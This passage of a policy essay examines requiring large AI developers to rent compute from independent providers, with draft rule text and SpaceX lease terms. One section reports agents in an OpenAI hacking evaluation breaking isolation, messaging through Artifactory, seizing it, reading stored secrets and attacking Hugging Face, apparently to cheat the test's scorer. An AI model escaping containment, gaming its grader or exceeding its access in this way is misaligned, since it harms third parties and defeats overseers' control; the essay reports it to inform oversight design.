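| Find 32,000 chips | In-house | Staff who assign chips; teams that lose theirs | The same staff | Internal scheduling records |
| | Rented | The same staff; the provider, if the developer needs extra chips | The same staff; the provider, if it gets a new order | Internal records; any new contract |
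| Start the run | In-house | A small training team | The team | Code and logs on company servers |
| | Rented | The team; the provider, once it asks what the job is for | The team; the provider, if the answer doesn't satisfy it | Internal logs; the developer's answer, true or false |
| Train for 90 days | In-house | The team; technicians who replace broken parts | The team and the technicians | Internal logs; the electricity company's meter |
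| | Rented | The team; provider staff who maintain the machines | The team; the provider, by cutting off the chips | The provider's records of chip-hours, power and traffic |
| Use the model | In-house | The people with access to it | The same people | Internal logs of its use |
| | Rented | The people with access; the provider sees only busy chips | The same people; the provider, by closing the whole account | Internal logs; chip-hours, without the content |

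When a developer runs its own hardware, everyone who could refuse the chief executive's orders works for him. They might still refuse, or go to the press, but he can replace them and have the company's logs deleted. He doesn't control the electricity company's meter, but its readings would probably reveal nothing. At Colossus 1's rate of power use, 32,000 chips would draw about 44 megawatts, less than 5% of the load on a one-gigawatt campus, and they would probably have drawn most of that power anyway.

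A large developer that rents its chips could start the run without giving the provider anything to refuse. It may already rent half a million chips under multi-year contracts, and it could move 32,000 of them from other projects without placing a new order. This is quite realistic because Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool. The provider would be involved only if it were required to monitor how customers use the chips they already rent and to ask about large jobs. Without that duty, renting would be little better than ownership at preventing the run.

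Separation would still leave better evidence. A chief executive can't order another company to destroy its invoices. If the provider asked about the job and somebody gave a false answer, that answer would also be on record, and the person who gave it might face prosecution. But an outsider's records don't prevent anything until someone reads them. An annual audit might arrive months after the model was finished, whereas a monthly comparison of the provider's records with the developer's reports could turn up about 23 million unexplained chip-hours when the model was only a third trained.

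A run ten times as large would be much harder to hide on either kind of hardware, because the developer would have to obtain ten times as many chips.

### What compute providers did during the attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested part of this argument. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack when AI agents, models that act on their own through software tools, broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The evaluation organization METR investigated the agents' behavior with help from Redwood Research. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer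 worked so that they could cheat it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts several chances OpenAI had to stop this earlier. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on June 27, which staff traced to agents that were using a shared software store, Artifactory, to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The people on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline and made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on July 7. Agents reached the open internet the next day, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

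Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm on July 19 was about a separate attack, by agents on OpenAI's infrastructure. Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, and made the connection with Hugging Face the day after the alarm.

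OpenAI's report contains no sign that any of its compute providers noticed the attack, warned anyone or cut anything off, though they may have. METR's investigation can't resolve this because it did not cover safeguards. At least some of OpenAI's research systems were in a public cloud. On July 19, agents created new entry points there that could have exposed internal systems to the internet, and they read 956 stored passwords and other secrets. The cloud company could perhaps have seen the new entry points, but OpenAI doesn't mention whether it did.

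The compute provider named in the published accounts is Modal, which was renting computers to another customer that had left a service open to anyone on the internet. Agents began running commands on that service on July 9 and later used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement to Reuters in which Modal's chief technology officer said that the company's platform and the barriers between customers had held. So Modal appears to have done its job as a securer, but the agents still used its hardware to attack someone else. None of the accounts reports that Modal noticed the agents' activity while it was happening.

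Records on outside machines did help after the attack. Hugging Face says it pieced together about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its own logs and from logs the agents had left on a rented code sandbox (quoted in Schneier 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Heim and colleagues recommend record keeping with this use in mind.

A provider with a legal duty to watch OpenAI probably would not have stopped the attack based on billing data, because OpenAI had approved the test and the chips were doing roughly what they would in any large test. Network traffic might have looked odd, but the agents sent it through Artifactory, a service they had permission to use. OpenAI believes its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but that system reads the reasoning models write as they work, which a compute provider normally has no right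 to see.

The attack was an accident, so it is a poor test of whether a provider would catch a chief executive's secret project. It does suggest that renting on today's terms provides little oversight. Missing information also seems to have been only part of the problem, because OpenAI's staff knew about the message board in June and let the test continue. An outsider with the same facts and less interest in finishing the test might have decided differently, but would have needed access that Heim and colleagues do not expect providers to have.

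### Providers that can't afford to refuse

Providers have a strong reason not to use whatever power they have. At 22V Research's estimate of $16 million per megawatt a year, a developer that rents one gigawatt pays its provider about $16 billion a year. Suppose the provider sees an unexplained job on 44 of the 1,000 megawatts. If it stops the job, there is a 5% chance that the developer takes its business elsewhere, so stopping it costs an average of $800 million of a year's revenue. If the provider keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that a regulator finds out. The fine would have to be more than $8 billion before refusing became the cheaper choice. (The percentages are invented, and lost revenue overstates lost profit, but a fine of even a quarter of that size would be enormous.)

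The host company's dependence on the developer is worse when the developer is a site's only tenant. If SB Energy cut OpenAI off at the Ohio campus, it would have to find another tenant for 8 gigawatts of computing in Pike County.

A rule could reduce this problem by leaving providers less to decide. If every provider had to send the regulator the same usage figures each month, a developer would have no reason to punish its provider for sending them. The regulator could then decide whether to stop a run. This seems better than relying on the provider's courage, and it makes it less likely that a provider would use safety as an excuse to pressure a customer. But most of the oversight would then come from the reporting duty and the regulator, and a developer that owns its hardware can report to a regulator too.

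### The same duties for in-house compute

Heim and colleagues would apply their scheme to in-house compute too, so that a developer can't escape it by describing its use of chips as internal. Because a company checking itself has reason to report falsely, they suggest inspections by the regulator, protection for whistleblowers, and rules like those that keep banks sound. They see a similar temptation when the provider and the developer are separate companies with close financial ties, since both profit from rapid progress. They come closest to recommending separation in those cases, where they want rules that ensure "sufficient independence" between the two and would consider using antitrust law to limit the partnerships.

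A good inspector could learn more than a landlord or a cloud company. The law could entitle inspectors to read code, interview engineers and count the chips, and a regulator wouldn't lose a customer by ordering a run to stop. A government with such inspectors and the will to use them could probably get most of the oversight expected from renting without making developers sell their data centers. But inspectors may visit only occasionally, while a provider's staff work with the machines every day. Inspectors also need a budget and political support, and a government can withdraw both.

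Separation is a weak protection when the government itself is the danger, even though a private provider could refuse to help a head of state. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the American government used surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. A government able to do that could presumably order a cloud company to keep a training run going and tell nobody.

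### Evaluators inside the company

Developers can also invite outsiders in. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a developer could see much of what a compute provider can't, including the models' behavior, the safety tests and the reasons for a training run.

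METR's investigation gives some idea of what this access can reveal. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analyzed about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They learned that agents had recognized the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway, which data on power use or chip-hours would not have revealed.

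OpenAI controlled the terms, however. It chose the dates that the investigators could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgment calls, though it stands by its conclusions. A provider that depends on one customer has a similar problem, though it risks losing rent rather than access.

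Embedded evaluators would at least be present before something went wrong. METR wants investigators to trace misbehavior back to the training that caused it and to judge whether a developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so people who already know the company's systems would have a head start. But under a voluntary pledge, the company decides whether the evaluators stay, and their presence doesn't give them the power to switch off a machine. A law could fix both problems by making their access compulsory and requiring the company to stop when they object.

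A chief executive could also hide a secret project from the evaluators. Evaluators who have examined ten training runs don't know whether there is an eleventh. A compute provider's records would be very useful here. If the developer is renting 500,000 chips, and the ten runs and all its other known work account for 468,000, the evaluators can ask what the other 32,000 are doing. With in-house hardware, they would need a trustworthy total from somewhere else, such as the chip maker's sales records or an inspector's count.

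## Drafting the rule: who is bound, and what counts as independent

A hospital that uses its own computers to train a small model for reading X-rays is an AI developer in the ordinary sense, but nobody proposes making it sell those computers. A rule requiring developers to rent their hardware therefore needs a threshold, and the obvious candidates are a developer's revenue, its spending on compute and the amount of training it does.

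### Which developers

Revenue is the easiest criterion to check. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft AI bill whose binding requirements apply to "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Free to Build* (aicentral, 2026). But a revenue test misses a developer that has raised billions and not yet sold anything, which may be the company outsiders most want to watch. By itself, the test would also cover any large bank that trains a model, which is presumably why the draft adds the word "frontier".

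Spending on compute is a better guide to what a developer can do, but a developer that owns its hardware doesn't get a bill. Google would have to work out what Gemini costs it, and the result would depend on its accounting choices. If Google spreads the price of a chip over six years instead of four, the chip's annual cost falls by a third. Google could get below a spending threshold this way while running the same hardware.

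Training compute avoids both problems. The 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a single run, but a developer can get around that with several smaller runs. A single-run threshold also ignores the experiments that come before the final run, which may need more compute than the run itself. A threshold on a developer's total training compute per year is harder to avoid. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10²⁶ operations would keep about 8,000 chips busy for a year. They would draw about 11 megawatts and cost very roughly $170 million to rent. Anthropic is spending on compute at about a hundred times that rate. A threshold of 10²⁷ operations a year would almost certainly still cover the five developers at the end of this section, and would leave out universities and most startups.

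The rule also has to add up the training done by all companies under common control. Otherwise Google could divide its work among ten subsidiaries that each stay just below the limit.

### Which hardware, and for which uses

Developers need some hardware of their own. Engineers test code on small clusters, and a security team may want a few racks that no outsider can touch. A rule could exempt clusters below a certain size, but a developer could then build twenty of them. Together, those clusters could serve users about as well as one large campus. They could also train models, though more slowly.

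It is safer to give each developer one allowance for everything it owns. An allowance of 10 megawatts would power about 7,300 chips like those at Colossus 1. Together, those chips would need 13 months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. Newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity, so a regulator would have to lower the allowance from time to time or set it in operations per second.

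Shepardson's *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers* describes an earlier Commerce Department plan to require reports on both models and clusters. A reporting rule can cover too much without doing much harm, since a company that reports unnecessarily loses only some staff time. A rule that makes companies sell data centers has to be drafted more carefully.

A rule meant to restrict training also has to cover data centers used for inference, which means running a model to produce answers. Otherwise developers could keep the machines that answer users' questions, and the same chips can often be used for training. Anthropic already moves its chips between the two. Reinforcement learning makes the line even harder to draw. In it, a model produces many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers that scored well.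 Much of the computation goes into producing the answers, which is inference. A developer with a large fleet reserved for customers could run this step at night, when fewer customers are awake. The rule can exempt phones and customers' own servers because the developer doesn't control them.

### Which rights to forbid

A rule that barred developers from holding legal title to their chips would be easy to avoid. A developer could sell its chips to a company owned by banks and immediately lease them back. The financing vehicle that leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic already has much the same effect, although Anthropic never owned those chips.

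A limit on the length of leases would deal with this. American accountants usually treat a lease as a purchase if it covers at least 75% of an asset's working life. A drafter could be stricter and set the limit at half a chip's useful life, which would be three years if the chip is useful for about six.

The limit should apply to leases of particular machines. A cloud company keeps some control over its hardware if it promises a customer 50,000 chips of some type but may move the customer's work to another building. This distinction is useful, though lawyers would soon get around the limit by writing contracts that give the provider a right to swap machines that it never uses.

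For oversight, who can shut the machines down matters more than who owns them. A provider that owns every chip still can't suspend the developer's access if the developer holds the only administrator accounts. The rule could let developers choose their software and encrypt their code, as long as the provider can suspend their access without their help.

A rule can't forbid exclusive use altogether, because other customers' jobs would interfere with a large training run. But the same lease limit can restrict how long exclusive use lasts.

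### Four degrees of separation

If a legislature wanted Google's hardware business and Gemini to be further apart, the mildest measure would be to require separate accounts. The hardware business would record what it charges Gemini, so a regulator could see whether Gemini pays less than Anthropic. Jack Corrigan of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have an advantage because they get compute at marginal cost, while other developers pay a premium. The three companies can also subsidize their AI work with cloud profits. Separate accounts would reveal both practices without preventing them. If Gemini pays $3 an hour for a chip that costs Google $2, the extra dollar stays within Google and its shareholders lose nothing.

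The rule could also require Google to give the two businesses separate managers and staff. That would keep details of Anthropic's orders away from the people who plan Gemini. Tying the hardware managers' bonuses only to hardware profits would also give them a reason to rent to whoever pays best. But separate management would do very little for oversight, because both teams would still answer to one chief executive, who could overrule them or tell the hardware staff to keep quiet about a training run.

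A separate legal entity would go further. Google could put its hardware into a subsidiary with its own board, contracts and debts. The subsidiary might survive if the model business failed, and it would have written agreements with Gemini's developer that a regulator could inspect. But its directors would still work for Google. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are generally expected to run it for the parent's benefit. As far as company law is concerned, they could turn Anthropic away whenever Google gained more than the subsidiary lost.

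Separate ownership removes that incentive, because the hardware company's shareholders would lose Anthropic's rent and get nothing from Gemini's extra sales. But companies often split by giving their existing shareholders stock in both halves, so the same people own both at first. This hardly matters when there are thousands of small shareholders, but it matters a lot if one person controls the votes. If SpaceX spun off xAI and Elon Musk controlled both companies, he could run them much as he did before.

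### Ramzanali's bill and its exemption for private clouds

The most detailed draft rule for separating ownership is the sample federal bill in *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a blueprint from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. The bill covers companies that offer infrastructure as a service (rented servers, storage and networks) or platform as a service (tools for running one's own software on that infrastructure). Twelve months after becoming law, it would bar these companies from owning, controlling or having a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or finished software services. They could still use AI to improve their own operations, provided they didn't offer it to customers.

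The bill also bars the two sides from sharing directors, officers, employees or contractors. It defines control as 25% of a company's shares, profits, assets on dissolution or board appointments. A broader test, taken from the rules on foreign investment, covers people who exercise control in other ways. A person who controls a cloud company also counts as a cloud provider, which would stop Musk from controlling the hardware company while owning the model company.

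Ramzanali sets no minimum size, arguing that small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and that new entrants should meet the same standards as everyone else. This makes sense for a rule about cloud companies, but it would be absurd in a rule about developers, because the rule would then cover the hospital.

Ramzanali would exempt fully private clouds. Companies of all sizes run their own computers, and he thinks this causes no market distortion that needs a remedy, so exempting private clouds makes the law easier to administer. He acknowledges that developers could still integrate vertically by building their own data centers, as Meta does. The exemption is sensible for a competition rule, because in-house hardware does little harm to rivals, but it would defeat most of the purpose of an oversight rule. It may also favor the richest companies since, as the Center for Security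 and Emerging Technology points out, only they can afford to build their own instead of relying on the cloud. Meta spent about $27 billion on data centers in 2024.

The exemption also depends on a company keeping its computing for its own use. If Meta rented one building's worth of computing to Anthropic, it might become a cloud provider and have to give up either that business or its models. This is unclear because the bill uses a government definition of cloud computing as "on-demand network access to a shared pool" of resources. A ten-year lease of a whole data center to one customer is hardly on demand, and it isn't shared, so the bill might not cover the largest deals in the industry.

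The bill's definition of a beneficial interest is too broad because it includes any access to a company's competitively sensitive information. A cloud company routinely learns such information about its customers, including when they order more chips. Read literally, the bill would give it a forbidden interest in every AI developer it serves. A court is unlikely to read it that way, but a drafter should limit the definition to information that an investor gets through its investment.

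### Other proposals, and how close they come to a duty to rent

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose nearly the same separation as Ramzanali. They would separate the cloud from the models and applications that run on it, so that cloud companies sell computing much as utilities sell electricity. Like Khan, they argue that separation is easier to administer than a duty to treat customers equally. They also propose that duty, because a separated cloud company could still favor some customers over others. They set no thresholds or ownership limits, so whoever writes the statute would still have to solve most of the problems in Ramzanali's bill.

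They also suggest cooperatives, which are companies owned by their users, to curb monopoly in AI. A hardware cooperative would conflict with a strict duty to rent. If ten developers each owned a tenth of a shared provider, none of them would control it, and each would have a reason to make sure the others got no special treatment. This would protect well against foreclosure but would be less effective at stopping dangerous training, since all ten owners might prefer a provider that asks few questions.

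The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, lists several versions of separation in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. One would keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Gemini and Claude). Another would make Big Tech companies divest their cloud businesses. A third would stop companies that make foundation models from entering other AI markets. This rule could prevent OpenAI from selling computing to outsiders, but probably not from owning chips for its own use.

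AI Now also raises the possibility of barring Big Tech companies from owning data centers at all. This is its closest idea to a developer-side rule, since it would cover Meta even if Meta didn't rent to anyone. But the wording covers a group of companies rather than an activity. OpenAI might not be covered because it isn't usually counted as Big Tech, while Amazon would be covered even if it stopped training models. AI Now lists its ideas only briefly and doesn't say how such a ban would work.

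### Testing whether a provider is independent

Once developers have to rent their hardware, the rule must specify whom they can rent from. The proposals tend to use broad terms. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *AI Neutrality* (2026), which deals with access to models, extends its fairness rule to businesses in which the supplier has "material interests". In Europe, the French government and 25 heads of cloud companies want "effective control" criteria in cloud purchasing, according to a brief by the International Center for Law & Economics, which argues against such categorical rules. Such terms can cover unusual arrangements, but companies planning a $40 billion campus need to know beforehand whether it is legal. A drafter can set numerical limits and add a general control test for arrangements that the limits miss.

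The limits below are illustrative.

| Tie between provider and developer | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 5% in either direction; nobody controls both | Alphabet's 14% of Anthropic, as of September 2025 |
| People and information | No board seats, observers or shared staff; no information beyond what the service requires | Engineers that cloud companies exchanged with their partners |
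| Revenue | No more than 25% of the provider's revenue from one developer | SB Energy's campus in Ohio, leased to OpenAI |
| Loans and guarantees | None | Google's possible support for Anthropic's leases |
| Exclusivity | Neither side agrees to deal only with the other | Microsoft as OpenAI's only cloud provider from 2019 |

The 25% threshold usually used for control is too high as a limit on shareholdings. In the earlier example of a hardware owner with a stake in one developer, turning away a third developer cost the owner $1 and brought in 90 cents, not counting its share of the partner's profits. Each percentage point of the partner's shares added 1.2 cents, so refusal became profitable once the stake passed about 8%, far below the level that would give the owner control. Those numbers are invented, but a 5% limit leaves some margin.

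Alphabet's stake in Anthropic would pass Ramzanali's 25% test but fail this 5% test. Non-voting shares would count too, because their owner still profits when the partner does well. According to Ramzanali, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by September 2025, but we can't tell from that amount what percentage Amazon owns now, since the percentage changes with every funding round. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company. If OpenAI then increased its number of shares by a little over 8% and Microsoft bought none, Microsoft would drop below 25% with no change in its incentives. It would still be far above 5%, so a small change like this wouldn't affect the result.

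The limit can't apply in the same way to outside investors who own shares in both developers and hardware providers. Large index funds hold more than 5% of many listed companies, and counting them might leave no provider independent of any developer. For outside investors, the rule only needs to forbid any one person or company from controlling both.

A provider that depends on one customer for much of its revenue may not be able to afford to refuse that customer. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (2026), a campaign group, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as entirely dependent on the dominant technology companies. In Ohio, developers and providers depend on each other. A regulator should measure each customer's share of revenue across the provider's whole corporate group, because landlords often put each site in a separate company with one tenant. New providers would also need a grace period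 of a few years, since their first customer supplies all their revenue at the start.

Some of the figures for this test may become public anyway. Tech Policy Press' *What Regulators Should Do About the AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* calls on the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make cloud companies report how much of their revenue comes from businesses in which they hold shares or debt. These reports would show circular spending, but they would miss a provider that depends on its biggest customer and holds none of that customer's shares or debt.

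Loans and guarantees can create a larger financial interest than shares. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus covers up to $105 billion, more than seven times what Microsoft reportedly invested in OpenAI. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia may have to pay instead, which gives it a strong reason to want OpenAI to keep growing. Cloud credits are a gentler influence, but Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* warns that they can steer startups toward building on the large companies' models. A rule could treat large credits as loans.

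### When the chipmaker owns part of the provider

A ban on ties between providers and developers doesn't obviously cover Nvidia's guarantee, because Nvidia is neither the landlord nor the tenant. The same difficulty applies to its investments in cloud companies. AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) describes how Nvidia gave smaller clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda Labs preferential access to its scarce H100 chips. Nvidia also invested $100 million in CoreWeave, which went on to borrow $2.3 billion. Nvidia did this partly to create competition for the largest clouds, and it worked to some extent, since Microsoft ended up renting from CoreWeave.

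Nvidia's money has therefore helped create the kind of provider that a duty to rent would need. But Nvidia also trains models, and in 2023 it was leasing servers inside other companies' data centers and renting them out to developers at a premium. If its training passed the threshold, Nvidia would count as a large developer, and every cloud company in which it held more than 5% would no longer count as independent. A drafter might want to exempt chipmakers to keep those clouds available. AI Now's toolkit suggests stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers, which would still let them invest in clouds.

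The best compromise is probably to let chipmakers that aren't large developers own shares in providers and guarantee leases, but forbid them to require that a site use only their chips. Nvidia could then keep its guarantee in Ohio but would have to drop the restriction to its own hardware. Without that restriction, it might decide that the guarantee was no longer worth giving.

A provider can also lose its independence after the contract starts. AI Now reports that some startups chose Oracle's cloud because Oracle didn't compete with them, while Oracle was reportedly considering its own language model. A provider that decides to train large models would have to tell its customers and the regulator well before it starts, so that customers have time to switch providers.

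### A short clause applied to five companies

The choices above fit into a clause like this:

> (1) A large developer may not hold controlling rights over more than 10 megawatts of AI hardware. It must rent any further AI hardware from independent providers.
>
> (2) A large developer is a company whose group performs more than 10²⁷ operations a year to train AI models. A group includes all companies that one person controls.
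>
> (3) AI hardware means the accelerators that train or run the developer's models in data centers, and the sites that house them.
>
> (4) A controlling right is legal title, exclusive use of a particular site or set of machines for more than three years, or administrator access that the provider cannot suspend.
>
> (5) An independent provider is a provider that is not a large developer and whose ties to every large developer stay within the limits on shares, people, revenue, guarantees and exclusivity.

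**Google** would have to choose between its accelerators and Gemini. If it kept Gemini, it would have to sell or spin off the data centers where Gemini is trained and run, then rent capacity in them. A spin-off to Alphabet's existing shareholders might not be enough, because the founders hold special voting shares and could control both companies. If Google kept the hardware, it would have to sell the business that develops Gemini. It would also have to cut its stake in Anthropic to 5% before it could supply Anthropic.

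The effect on the rest of Google is less clear. Ramzanali notes that Google also designs TPUs and runs the dominant search engine, where it uses AI. The clause doesn't stop a developer from designing chips and selling them to a provider. But the systems that rank search results and recommend videos are AI models too, and if they count, Google couldn't keep both Gemini and the accelerators behind those products. Limiting the clause to general-purpose models would exempt those systems, but it would create a new argument over which chips are used for what.

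The rule looks simplest to apply to **Meta**, which trains large models on its own machines and would have to sell the machines or stop training at that scale. But as with Google, much depends on what counts as an AI model, because Meta also uses accelerators to rank posts and choose advertisements. It would have a strong incentive to describe as many chips as possible as advertising hardware.

**SpaceX** would have to give up either its Colossus data centers or xAI. It couldn't treat Grok as an internal tool, because it also offers the model to outside developers, according to Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. Musk couldn't personally take over whichever business SpaceX gave up, because the two would still form one group. If SpaceX sold xAI to someone else, it could keep renting GPUs to Anthropic, as long as Anthropic supplied no more than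 a quarter of SpaceX's revenue. Because SpaceX also has rocket and satellite businesses, it might pass a revenue test that a specialized cloud company with the same contract would fail.

**OpenAI** may have little to sell today, but the clause would disrupt its plans. If it turns out to own the Georgia campus, it would have to find a buyer. Its 20-year lease on the Ohio site is far longer than the three-year limit. A provider could take over that lease, install and run the machines, and rent them to OpenAI for shorter periods. Before SB Energy could be that provider, its parent SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, would probably have to sell some of its OpenAI shares. Microsoft would probably have to do the same to remain a supplier. The published terms don't show whether Nvidia's guarantee would continue if the tenant changed.

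**Anthropic** probably owns little AI hardware that it would have to sell, since it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its leases are a bigger problem, because the chip leases from Broadcom run for five years and some of the site leases for 20. Anthropic would have to transfer them to a provider or shorten them. The partners in Theseus Infrastructure, Anthropic's venture with Macquarie and GIC, haven't said whether Anthropic will own any of the equity. If it takes more than 5%, Theseus can't be its independent provider.

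Anthropic would also lose most of its suppliers. Google and SpaceX are large developers, and Amazon and Microsoft probably train enough to count as large developers too. Nscale might fail the revenue test if Anthropic signs the second contract, which would bring Anthropic's commitments there to nearly $90 billion. If the whole clause took effect at once, Anthropic would have to give up its own leases and would have hardly anyone to rent from. The rule would have to separate the providers first, and start the duty to rent only when enough of them qualified.

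## On what terms providers must supply, and when they may cut a developer off

Under a duty to rent, a developer could no longer escape an expensive or unhelpful provider by leasing its own chips and sites, as Anthropic has done. The law must therefore also require providers to supply developers, and specify when they may stop.

### Adapting a neutrality rule to hardware

The sample neutrality statute from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator applies to companies that sell access to models, but most of it would also work for hardware. A provider could not discriminate unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access. When computing power ran short, it could not favor companies it had a stake in. It could not charge customers for leaving or use what it learned about their business to compete with them. It would also have to publish its prices, policies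 on refusing service and rules on who gets priority.

Equal treatment doesn't guarantee service, because a provider that rents a whole site to one developer for three years has nothing left to offer anyone else. The duty to serve should therefore apply whenever capacity becomes available. American gas pipelines often announce new capacity before they build it and let anyone bid. A compute provider could do the same with each new building and accept any developer that can pay and meets its published security conditions.

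Publishing every price is riskier for hardware than for models. Few companies can supply 100,000 chips, and if each can see what the others charge, they can all keep prices high without agreeing to. Providers could file their prices confidentially with the regulator instead. They should still have to give written reasons to any developer they refuse, with a copy to the regulator.

The sample statute also has a drafting error that matters more for hardware, because a provider needs a clear right to stop attacks launched from its own machines. The statute says that nothing in it requires a company to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", but its drafters surely meant that a company *may* do so.

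### Who goes without when chips are scarce

Suppose a provider opens a building with 100,000 chips, and three developers ask for 120,000, 60,000 and 20,000 of them. If the provider shares the chips in proportion to the requests, each developer gets half of what it asked for. But the largest can raise its share from 60,000 to 75,000 by doubling its request, which cuts the smallest developer's share from 10,000 to 6,250. Soon every developer would ask for far more than it needs. A nonrefundable deposit on every chip requested would discourage this, though it would discourage a rich developer less.

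Dividing the chips according to last year's use removes developers' reason to exaggerate their needs, but it favors those already ahead. An auction offers everyone the same terms, but the largest developer could buy all the chips. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator reads the FTC's study as showing that one cloud company gave its AI partner priority over a startup in the queue for chips, though the FTC staff's own conclusions don't go that far. An auction would prevent that kind of favoritism, but the startup might still be outbid and get no chips.

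A training run planned for three months on 20,000 chips would take almost ten months on 6,250. It would be better to let developers take turns, so that the small one gets all 20,000 chips for a shorter time. Taking turns doesn't work as well for serving users, who want answers every day, but a developer can spread users' demand over the day. Anthropic did so this spring by making subscribers use up their allowances faster during busy hours (Alderson, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, 2026). Its revenue and usage were growing at an 80-fold annual rate, and it had planned for tenfold (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026).

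A reasonable compromise would be to auction most of each new building's capacity and reserve perhaps a fifth for smaller developers, in blocks large enough to train on. In the example, that would cover the smallest developer's whole request. The provider would earn less from the reserved fifth, so the other customers would probably pay more.

### What the SpaceX leases say

Most large compute contracts are secret, but securities filings disclose the main terms of two that SpaceX signed with competitors in 2026. In May, Anthropic announced that it would take all of the roughly 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a draft prospectus for its share sale, later described the agreements as covering about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus 2.

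*SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that Google signed for about 110,000 GPUs on June 5. Anthropic then enlarged its agreements. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June terms with those in Anthropic's October prospectus.

| Term | Anthropic, as of June | Anthropic, as of October | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | $920 million |
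| Ramp-up | May and June 2026, at a reduced fee | Full delivery expected in December 2026 | Through September 2026, at a reduced fee |
| Planned end | May 2029 | During 2029 | June 2029 |
| Either side may first give notice | After three months | After January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other | After December 31, 2026 |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

The contracts commit the parties to much less than their planned length suggests. Google would pay about $30.4 billion over 33 months, but it could give notice at the start of 2027 and leave around the end of March, having paid the full fee for six months, or $5.5 billion. According to Virginia Business, Google could also leave at once, or pay a reduced fee for the chips it had received, if SpaceX missed its September 30 deadline and a further month's grace. Google doesn't seem to be planning to leave. In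 November, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reported Elon Musk's statement that Google wants more capacity.

An average month has about 730 hours, so Google's price is

$$\frac{\$920\text{ million}}{110{,}000\ \text{GPUs} \times 730\ \text{hours}} \approx \$11.46\ \text{per GPU-hour}$$

The fee covers much more than the chip. Business Standard lists ordinary processors, memory and related components, and the fee presumably also pays for the building, cooling, electricity and SpaceX's profit. Alderson puts electricity at about 1% of Anthropic's rent, but he compares the power bill for Colossus 1 alone with a fee that covers chips at both sites, so the true share is probably a little higher. Google also pays for hours when the chips are idle. If it keeps them busy 70% of the time, each useful hour costs about $16.

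Anthropic paid only $5.27 per GPU-hour on the June terms. (Dividing its fee by the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 gives $7.78, which is too high for the same reason.) Google could complain under an equal-terms rule that it was paying more than twice as much as a competitor.

SpaceX could answer that Anthropic ordered three times as many chips. It could also point to differences in the hardware. Alderson suspects that Google is getting a newer type of chip, and Tom's Hardware describes Colossus 1 as a mix of chip generations that suits running models better than training them. To settle the complaint, a regulator would have to compare prices for the same amount of useful work, for example by running a standard training job on both sets of machines.

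Some deals are even harder to compare because the customer provides something besides money. In April, SpaceX agreed to supply GPUs to Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers. The companies also agreed to improve models together, and SpaceX got an option to buy Cursor. SpaceX told investors it expected to improve its own models, including Grok, with data on how programmers use Cursor. A neutrality rule would need to value that data or require customers to pay in cash.

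### How SpaceX could take the chips back

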